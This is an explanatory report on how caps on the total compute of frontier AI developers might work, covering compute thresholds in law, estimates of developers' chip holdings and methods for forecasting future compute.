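# Limiting and forecasting the total compute used by frontier AI developers

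## What is aggregate compute, and why would anyone limit it?

Aggregate compute is the total computation that a company, a country or the world uses for artificial intelligence (AI) over a stated period. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, use it to train new models, to run the experiments that precede training runs, and to run finished models for customers and their own staff. The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough but useful guide to what the model can do. Several governments have set legal thresholds based on this amount, nearly always for individual models. Limits on aggregate compute would go further, but so far they are mostly proposals.

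People propose these limits for different reasons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a halt, chiefly because, it argues, developers are not on track to solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) before they build AI far more capable than people. It says a halt would also help against geopolitical upheaval, mass unemployment and misuse. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), an early full statement of the case for governing AI through compute, gives a milder reason, that slowing down might make sense if AI progress outruns work on safety and security, or if society has had too little time to prepare. It presents this as an option without recommending it, and its nineteen authors differed a good deal over which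 measures would be desirable at all.

### Chips and operations

"Compute" can mean hardware, the chips in a building, or the work that the hardware does, and a limit could apply to either. The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed. Chips can work at different levels of precision, usually with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and they are faster with the shorter ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute that every operation be counted the same whatever its precision.

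Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents (H100e). The measure is convenient but a little crude, because running a model for users depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so a limit written in H100e would have missed much of that growth.

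Chips are a stock and operations are a flow. To get from the first to the second one needs a length of time and a utilisation rate, the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Take a million H100s, each with a peak 16-bit speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s (close to 10^15), and suppose they run at 40% of that speed for a year of 3.15 × 10^7 seconds:

10^6 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP

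The result depends on the assumptions. Sastry and colleagues assume 30% utilisation in a calculation of their own, which would reduce the year's total to about 9.4 × 10^27 operations. An H100 is also roughly twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a developer that trains in the shorter format could get up to twice the operations from the same chips. A cap on chips therefore only loosely limits the number of operations, and enforcing a cap on operations requires knowing how heavily the chips have been used.

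The largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The imaginary fleet could complete 25 runs of that size a year. Larger runs may well have taken place, as developers increasingly keep these figures private. A fleet of this size is realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that three developers each had more than a million H100e at the end of 2025.

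Frontier AI developers use compute for experiments, training and inference. Before training a model, researchers run many smaller experiments to find out which designs and data work. Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, and continues with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which refine it. Inference is the running of a trained model. A single answer takes very little compute, but a popular model gives so many that inference can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude over the model's life. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference. In 2024, most of the company's research and training compute went to experiments. If that pattern held, the final training runs took less than a quarter of its total compute in 2025.

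### A line for one model and a limit on the whole

The laws in force set compute thresholds for individual models. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. That count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on the same model, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, also used 10^26.

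Developers may legally cross the compute thresholds in these laws, but doing so brings duties such as reporting and testing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats a threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. The 2023 order came closer to addressing total compute, since it required companies to report any very large computing cluster and the computing power available in it, but it did not cap that power. California's law sets a company-wide threshold for revenue but not for compute. Its heaviest duties fall on developers whose revenues, together with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review.

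Suppose a law stricter than any of these banned training any model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer with the million H100s from the earlier example could still train 120 models a year at that limit. If it bought another million, it could train 240, doubling its total compute without making any single run larger or breaking the law. It could also use all of that compute for experiments, or to run a hundred thousand copies of a model it already had.

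It is already physically possible to do many large training runs in one data centre while keeping each below California's threshold. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs a month the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and expected one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of California's threshold, so twenty such runs would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP in total, four times the threshold. The lower European threshold covers each of these runs, but it only gives the provider more duties and doesn't limit the number of runs. More models are also expected to pass the higher threshold. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP came out in February 2025, and Epoch AI, extrapolating from the trend, expects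 about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

A cap on total compute also loosely caps the size of the largest model, because no single training run can use more than the total.

One argument for per-model thresholds, that the largest model is the dangerous one and the rest hardly matters, was stronger when most of a model's ability came from one enormous pre-training run. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how companies turned to improving models that had already been pre-trained, and for a time got comparable gains far more cheaply. Sastry and colleagues also note that compute arguably drives algorithmic progress, because researchers who have more of it can test more designs and see effects that appear only at scale. If so, a rule that doesn't count experiments leaves out much of what makes the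 next model better, though exactly how much is an empirical question.

A "compute cap" can limit individual AI systems or an actor's total compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* mainly proposes the first kind, a worldwide ban on developing individual AI systems above a threshold. An aggregate cap would instead give an actor a budget, such as a number of FLOP per year or a number of chips, and count all of the actor's compute against it. An allocation floor, a related measure, doesn't limit the total but requires a minimum share of it to go to a stated purpose, such as serving customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 proposal, would have the government adjust such minimums as measured capabilities change.

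### Why compute is the thing to limit

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which nobody can take back once it is public. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. People are hard to measure, and a free society tightly limits what a regulator may do with them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to regulate because of four physical and commercial facts about chips.

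Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its building can cover several football fields. Compute is also excludable, meaning that nobody else can use a chip while one user occupies it, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off. It is countable, since chips come in whole numbers with published specifications. Very few firms can make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML builds all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. In 2022, fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's new chips was a high-end data-centre chip for AI, so a rule could in principle leave phones, laptops and game consoles alone.

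Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design was above 90% when Sastry and colleagues wrote, but Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. A regulator could no longer cover nearly the whole market by dealing with a single designer. The claim that compute is easy to count is also much truer of hardware than of its use. A satellite image can show a data centre, but not whether its machines are training a model, answering customers or doing something unrelated to AI.

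The same paper sketches early ideas for how a government might limit total compute. The bluntest is a yearly quota on AI chip production, which would cap how much compute anyone could add. Another is a "compute reserve", in which a government or group of governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price and release them at a pace it chose. In one example, the reserve reviews progress every six months, finds it somewhat too fast, and fills only half of each order, keeping the rest of the chips. Existing chips would stay where they are, so total compute would still grow, but more slowly. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could also cap each customer's use.

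There are serious objections to limiting aggregate compute, and Sastry and colleagues raise most of them themselves. Algorithms improve, by one estimate as much as if training compute doubled every nine months, so a fixed cap permits more capable models each year. A limit restricts useful work as well as dangerous work, and by raising the price of chips it most hurts the users who can barely afford them now. It also gives whoever sets it a power over an entire technical field that societies rarely entrust to policymakers. Rivals outside the limit carry on, which matters because the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

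Another difficulty is that a cap has an effect only if it is lower than the amount of compute the developer would otherwise have used. That amount can only be estimated, which is why limiting compute and forecasting it belong together. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, estimates that spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Compute use may not grow at the same rate as spending, but suppose it did, and a government capped a developer at twice today's level. With threefold growth, the developer would reach the cap in under eight months, and after two years it would be limited to two-ninths of what it would otherwise have used. With fourfold growth, it would reach the cap in six months and be limited to an eighth after two years. If growth instead fell to 1.4-fold a year, the developer would not reach the cap within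 two years.

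## How is a developer's compute use measured, and how large is it?

A developer can measure its own compute use quite accurately because it has records of the jobs its chips have run. Without those records, outsiders have to estimate it from electricity figures, chip sales, leaked bills and pictures of buildings. Their estimates can be imprecise. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, for example, ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100e.

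### Counting from inside the company

A developer can count the operations in a training run from the model's design and the amount of data. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, so the usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

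6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The rule needs adjusting for some models and training methods. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters count. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many trial answers before learning from them, which takes additional operations.

The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, rated speed and utilisation rate. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At 990 trillion FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, those chips would need about 66 days to do 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the utilisation rate.

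The Frontier Model Forum accepts both methods. It considers the formula more precise and often preferable, and suggests that firms could use the hardware method first to identify which models need a careful count. Its description of the hardware method multiplies chip-days by peak speed and leaves out utilisation. Taken literally, that would put Llama 3 405B at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the formula's result and almost at California's threshold. This overcount does little harm in a first pass, since the formula can correct it. Under a yearly budget, though, operations that the chips never performed would count against the company's limit.

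The Forum's rule counts every operation the same, whatever its precision, on the view that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Under a cap on operations, a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training would therefore exhaust its budget up to twice as fast. If the cap were on chips instead, the switch would make no difference.

The Frontier Model Forum's principles exclude some computation from the total. During training, developers often discard some intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. The Forum excludes this recalculation because it doesn't improve the model. It also excludes compute spent on versions and branches of a model that the developer discards. Models trained together count as one, while a chatbot and a separately trained safety filter count as two. Approximations are acceptable if they change the total by less than 5%.

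These rules make sense for a threshold on single models, where the compute count is a proxy for the finished model's capabilities. They would work badly for a limit on the whole company, because discarded branches are a normal part of research and the compute spent on them helps to produce the next model. The 5% tolerance is also large at this scale. Under the previous section's assumptions, 5% of what a million H100s can do in a year is about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the training run of Grok 4.

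Counting chip-hours is probably the only practical way to measure a company's total compute use. Writing a formula for each of thousands of small experiments and every customer conversation would take too much work. But they all occupy chips for some time, and the software that assigns jobs to chips can log that time as the jobs run.

### Estimating from outside

Analysts can estimate how many chips exist from chip companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database explains how this works for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI divides the revenue among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia tells its investors, and then divides each share by an estimated price per chip, because Nvidia doesn't publish its prices. Reports from 2024 put the price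 of an H100 between $20,000 and $40,000, and Epoch AI used $25,000 to $32,000 for that year.

Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's estimate. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. He was counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so his figure amounts to 3 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's calculation gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Its Hopper figure is close to Huang's, but its Blackwell figure is about 15% lower, and Epoch AI hasn't fully explained the difference.

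Nvidia is the best-documented company. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys from Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements. It estimates the price of a chip by adding a likely profit margin to the production cost. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates.

Sales figures also overstate working capacity, because a chip that Nvidia has sold may still be in a warehouse or on a lorry. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, once reported that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Overheating racks delayed many Blackwell systems for months in early 2025. Epoch AI assumes a lag of 1.5 to 6 months but says detailed evidence is lacking.

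Chip sales say little about which developer is using the chips, and for that analysts turn to electricity, spending and the data centres themselves. The power available to a developer limits how many chips it can run. A cloud bill, divided by the hourly price of a chip, gives the number of chip-hours it paid for. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, from which Epoch AI infers that it was spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year when 2024 ended. At an estimated $1.95 per H100e-hour, and with 8,760 hours in a year:

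$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 210,000 H100e

Satellite images help to date the growth of large sites. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes a database that combines these images with permit records to track the compute, power use and construction of big data centres. xAI's parent company did not report its computing capacity for the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates from satellite images that xAI's Colossus 2 site was still running only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026. Images are less useful where a cloud company owns the building, because they can't show who is renting the machines inside.

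### From OpenAI's gigawatts to its chips

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its computing capacity over several years, and it gave the figures in gigawatts (GW) of power. Its capacity was 0.2 GW when 2023 ended, tripled to 0.6 GW over the next year, and had reached roughly 1.9 GW by the close of 2025.

Converting OpenAI's gigawatt figure into a number of chips depends on whether it covers the computing equipment alone or the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on the equipment alone, both because the industry usually quotes power that way and because the other reading would give a surprisingly low result, just over 1 million H100e for the end of 2025. The estimate therefore depends slightly on what Epoch AI expected to find.

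The next step is to work out which chips used the power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips it added each year matched the mix that Nvidia was selling, with a lag of about a quarter. An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s comes to about 1,210 H100e. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had, on this reasoning, about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, which averages out at 945 H100e per megawatt:

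1,900 MW × 945 H100e per MW ≈ 1.8 million H100e

Epoch AI's full model also includes some older, less efficient chips and varies each uncertain input within a plausible range. Its median is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its medians for the end of 2023 and the end of 2024 are 103,000 and 386,000. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an earlier Epoch AI analysis from May, gave similar estimates of 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million.

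OpenAI's power rose 9.5-fold in those two years and its compute about 17-fold. Compute grew faster because better chips raised the compute per megawatt from roughly 500 H100e to more than 900. A limit set in megawatts would therefore have let the company nearly double its compute without using more power.

Epoch AI checked its result against OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It used these totals to estimate the company's rate of spending at the end of each year, then divided that rate by rental prices at the time. This gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, within 6% of the estimate from power. For the end of 2024 it gives 506,000, nearly a third more than the 384,000 estimated from power, though the ranges overlap. The two methods use different inputs, so their close agreement for 2025 is reassuring, but the larger gap for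 2024 suggests that the agreement was partly luck.

All of these figures are for capacity, and Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much of that capacity developers used. If OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e ran for a full year at 40% of their 16-bit speed, they would do about 2.2 × 10^28 operations, or about 1.6 × 10^28 at 30%.

### The other developers and the world

In September 2026, Epoch AI replaced its rough May figures with a dataset on five developers, including xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI. The table shows both sets of figures, along with estimates for the end of 2024 from Epoch AI's documentation, all in H100e.

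| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025, as estimated in May 2026 | End of 2025, as estimated in September 2026 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | about 1.7 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | slightly under half of Google's 4 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1 million or more | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
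| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | about half of Meta's compute | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 203,000 | 600,000–700,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The xAI estimate is the most certain, because the company runs most of its chips at two sites near Memphis and has made specific statements about them. Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and the first part of Colossus 2 had about 278,000. Rented chips and smaller sites probably added 60,000. Epoch AI's documentation now gives a total of 635,000, which allows for a one-in-three chance that some of the next batch of chips at Colossus 2 was already running.

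The main source for Anthropic's compute is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its own investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Much of that power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide less computing power per watt than Nvidia's Blackwells, so Epoch AI uses an average of 865 H100e per megawatt and estimates a total of 1.19 million H100e. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, yet it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. A total above 1 million H100e still fits what is known of its sites. One Amazon campus in Indiana, which Epoch AI presumes Anthropic had mostly or entirely to itself, held about 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic also rents many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

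Google and Meta own far more compute than their frontier labs use, which makes the labs' use hard to estimate. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI thinks 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves the cloud business, which includes companies' use of Google's own Gemini models. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall. That comes to about 1.6 million H100e, an estimate that Epoch AI says takes "significant guesswork". Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people, and analysts in mid-2025 put that share at 50 to 60%. Epoch AI attributes about half of Meta's compute to its frontier lab, based on reasoning it calls "vibe-sy".

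OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals could also shift by 10 to 25% depending on whether they include the compute that cloud companies use to serve the two developers' models. This is partly a question of definition, so better data wouldn't settle it.

The world total is estimated from chip sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the chips sold so far came to more than 15 million H100e and needed over 10 GW of power. By May, Epoch AI put sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. About 16 million of these were running if chips enter use one quarter after sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters. The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the 16 million or about half of the 12 million. The true share is probably below half even with the two-quarter lag, because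 that lag would also reduce the estimates for DeepMind and Meta.

World capacity has grown since then. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the combined 8-bit speed of all AI chips sold to date rose 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The two-quarter lag above implies that sales had reached about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, so the total a year later would be about 31 million H100e, not all of it installed. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, measured in H100e, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Epoch AI also estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about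 10% in China, including chips made there.

There is no equally careful update for individual developers. SpaceX's two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, but SpaceX had started renting Colossus 1 and possibly some of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that this left SpaceX's own lab with about 1.1 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expected its compute to cost $50 billion in 2026, about three times the 2025 total. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, a rate of about $40 billion a year. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

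Spending was a decent guide to compute in 2025, but chip rental prices now vary too much to convert that $40 billion into a reliable number of chips. In August 2025, analysts found three-year rentals at $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. Google has since agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100e, which works out at $4.50 per H100e-hour. Anthropic's spending would pay for 3 million H100e at $1.50 an hour but only 1 million at $4.50. Anthropic probably had more than 1 million at the end of 2025, so its average price must be well under $4.50, but that still leaves a very wide range.

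### Training, experiments and inference

OpenAI used half of its 2025 compute for research and development (R&D), at a cost of about $8 billion. Epoch AI estimates that this half amounted to about 900,000 H100 equivalents by the end of the year. R&D's share was larger in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, which implies that less than half went to inference.

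There is very little evidence for the other developers. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training takes about 40% of all Google's compute. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half goes to the cloud business, since that would leave only 10% for consumer products, advertising and everything else. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported spending $16.8 billion on "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025. Most of it probably paid for AI research, but the total includes philanthropy and legal costs, and some of the research money paid for staff. Epoch AI treats the figure as weak support for the idea that DeepMind used around 1 million H100e for R&D.

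Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* separates R&D compute from other compute for only three companies, Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, because it lacks data for others. Its numbers for Anthropic rely on press reports, including the company's "optimistic" projections from December 2025. They are also shares of spending, which are an imperfect guide to shares of computing operations when a company uses new, expensive chips for one purpose and old ones for another.

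It is harder still to establish how much of the total goes to final training runs, since a company's accounts don't separate them from the experiments that came before, but the size of known runs gives some idea. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the chips xAI had at the end of 2024 could do about 2.5 × 10^27 operations in a year, and those it had at the end of 2025 about 7.7 × 10^27, so the run was equivalent to between 6% and 20% of a year's work. If the run's utilisation was lower, it took a larger share of the chips' time. Meta's largest disclosed run of 2025, for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. Meta's frontier lab had about 248,000 H100e at the end of 2024, so the run would have occupied about an eighth of that capacity while it was under way. Both cases fit OpenAI's 2024 pattern, in which final runs were the smaller part of the total, but they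 are only two cases, and neither includes runs that the companies kept secret.

R&D compute is also getting harder to distinguish from inference compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A coding agent is a finished model writing software, so running it is inference, but the researchers' use of it goes into building the next model and therefore counts as R&D compute under the definition used here. Generating trial answers in reinforcement learning is similarly a form of inference that counts as R&D. An inspector who could see only that a chip was running a finished model couldn't tell whether it was doing research or serving customers.

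### Why rated speed misstates inference capacity

H100e measures how fast a chip can do arithmetic, but for inference the limit is often the chip's memory. To write each new token, a model has to fetch its parameters from memory, along with stored data about everything earlier in the conversation. Slow memory leaves the arithmetic units idle, and if the memory is too small, the chip can serve only a few conversations at once.

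Nvidia's H200 has the same rated 8-bit speed as the H100, so each counts as one H100e. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100, and reads its memory about 40% faster. GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* cites an Nvidia test in which the H200 ran a Llama model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100. Nvidia makes the chip and GMI Cloud is a vendor, so 1.9 is best treated as a favourable case.

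Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index in November 2026 in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). The index estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (ixbt.com, 2026), the model in the standard task already has 262,000 tokens of earlier material in memory, about as much as a few novels, and processes roughly 1,000 new tokens for each request. A chip's score therefore depends on the size and speed of its memory, its links to other chips and its ability to use short number formats, as well as its arithmetic speed.

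A GB300, the later version of Blackwell, has about 2.5 times the rated 8-bit speed of an H200 but 8 times its inference capacity. By mid-2026 Blackwell chips made up half of the world's rated compute and about 73% of its agentic inference capacity. This is why inference capacity grew much faster than rated compute in the year to mid-2026. Inference capacity grew 4.6-fold that year, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 that reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each kind the makers had shipped.

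Suppose a government capped a developer at 1 million H100e, and the developer had filled its allowance with H200s. It could replace them with about 400,000 GB300s and stay within the cap, but it could then run as many agents as it could with 3.2 million H200s. If the government was worried about large numbers of agents working at once, the cap would do little to limit that danger.

The index describes what the hardware could do in theory on one kind of task and ignores how good the software is. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, when Epoch AI compared the index with the real performance of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, a GB300 handled only about half as much as predicted. The comparison between chips still holds if older chips fall short by the same proportion, but if only the GB300 falls short, its advantage over the H200 shrinks from eightfold to fourfold,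 and the developer in the example gains only 1.6-fold. The index would also be of little use for a cap on training, because its standard task is nothing like a training run.

Capacity can change even when the chips stay the same. Reading a long prompt is mostly arithmetic, while writing the answer depends mostly on memory. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia system that assigns these two stages to separate groups of chips, so each group can specialise. The chips then spend less time waiting, although their rated speed is unchanged. A developer that rearranged its data centre this way could serve more users or run more agents without changing its total in H100e.

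## How well can future compute use be forecast?

A forecast of a developer's compute starts from an estimate of its current compute, and even the estimate for OpenAI, the best-documented developer, could be off by more than a quarter. After a year or two, the growth rate matters more than the starting point. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year has 64 times as much after three years, while one growing 2.5-fold has about 16 times as much. Forecasters can extend past growth, add up the supply of chips and power, or rely on announced plans. For OpenAI at the end of 2027, these three methods give estimates between 12 million and 28 million H100e. A fourth method divides a projected total among models of different sizes to predict how many will pass a given size.

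### Extending past growth

The simplest method assumes that compute will keep multiplying by the same factor. If C₀ is today's amount and g is the yearly growth factor, the amount after t years is:

C(t) = C₀ × g^t

Most published growth factors are for the compute used to train single models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts growth for the most notable models at 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI has recommended 4- to 5-fold a year as a summary of the recent trend and a starting point for forecasts, before accounting for bottlenecks. Its current figure for frontier language models is 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Compounded over three years, that interval becomes 64-fold to 216-fold.

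The record for a company's whole capacity is much shorter. On Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025. If it grew fourfold a year from 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, it would reach about 7 million at the end of 2026, 28 million at the end of 2027 and 112 million at the end of 2028. A forecaster who had applied the 2024 growth rate to 2025 would have predicted 1.45 million H100e for the end of that year, 17% below the present estimate. That is a good result, but three year-end figures allow only this one test, and Epoch AI says they are too few for a stable trend line.

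The forecast also depends on which years the forecaster fits. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022, and that Nvidia's part of it grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019. Over three years, the higher rate gives 36-fold growth and the lower one 12-fold. The rates differ partly because one covers all chip designers and the other only Nvidia, but starting in 2022 also gives more weight to the boom that followed ChatGPT. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI finds that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

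### Building up from supply

Forecasters can instead ask how many chips the industry will be able to buy, install and power. The growth in computing power sold each year is roughly the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in what a dollar buys. The hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023:

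1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5

This matches the observed growth in sales, though it isn't an independent check, because Epoch AI derives performance per dollar from spending and chip sales. The calculation assumes that chips keep the same share of capital spending and that performance per dollar improves steadily, but performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

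Forecasters then have to add new sales to the chips already in place. Cumulative chip sales reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, so about 13 million were sold that year. If yearly sales grow 2.5-fold, they reach 33 million H100e in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, which brings the cumulative total to 53 million and then 137 million. Growth in the stock slows from threefold in 2025 to 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, even though sales are still growing 2.5-fold a year.

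Not all of these chips will be running at the end of 2027. With a lag of one quarter between sale and use, about 108 million H100e would be in operation by then. With a lag of two quarters, it would be about 86 million. At this rate of growth, an extra quarter of delay therefore reduces the world's working capacity by about a fifth.

Analysts can also check the forecast against power supply. The forecast 108 million H100e would draw about 89 GW at the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200, which is 1,210 H100e per megawatt. AI compute already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so meeting the forecast would require a large expansion of power, more efficient chips, or both. But a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so most of the very large sites that will run in 2027 are already under construction and visible to analysts.

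AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, used this approach in 2025. It studied supply-chain bottlenecks and projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, or about tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100e. That rate implied about 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 28 million in the middle of 2026. Epoch AI's later data on chips sold suggest about 20 million and 31 million. The forecast was fairly accurate, about a tenth too low after fifteen months, though the two sources may count uninstalled chips differently.

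Supply forecasts don't show who will use the chips. OpenAI had about 11% of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. It would have about 12 million H100e at the end of 2027 if it kept that share, or about 21 million if its share rose by a third each year.

### Using announced plans

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI forecasts internally that its data centres will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Forecasters can convert a plan like this into compute as they do OpenAI's past power figures, if the company finishes on time, the figure covers only computing equipment, and they can guess which chips the data centres will use.

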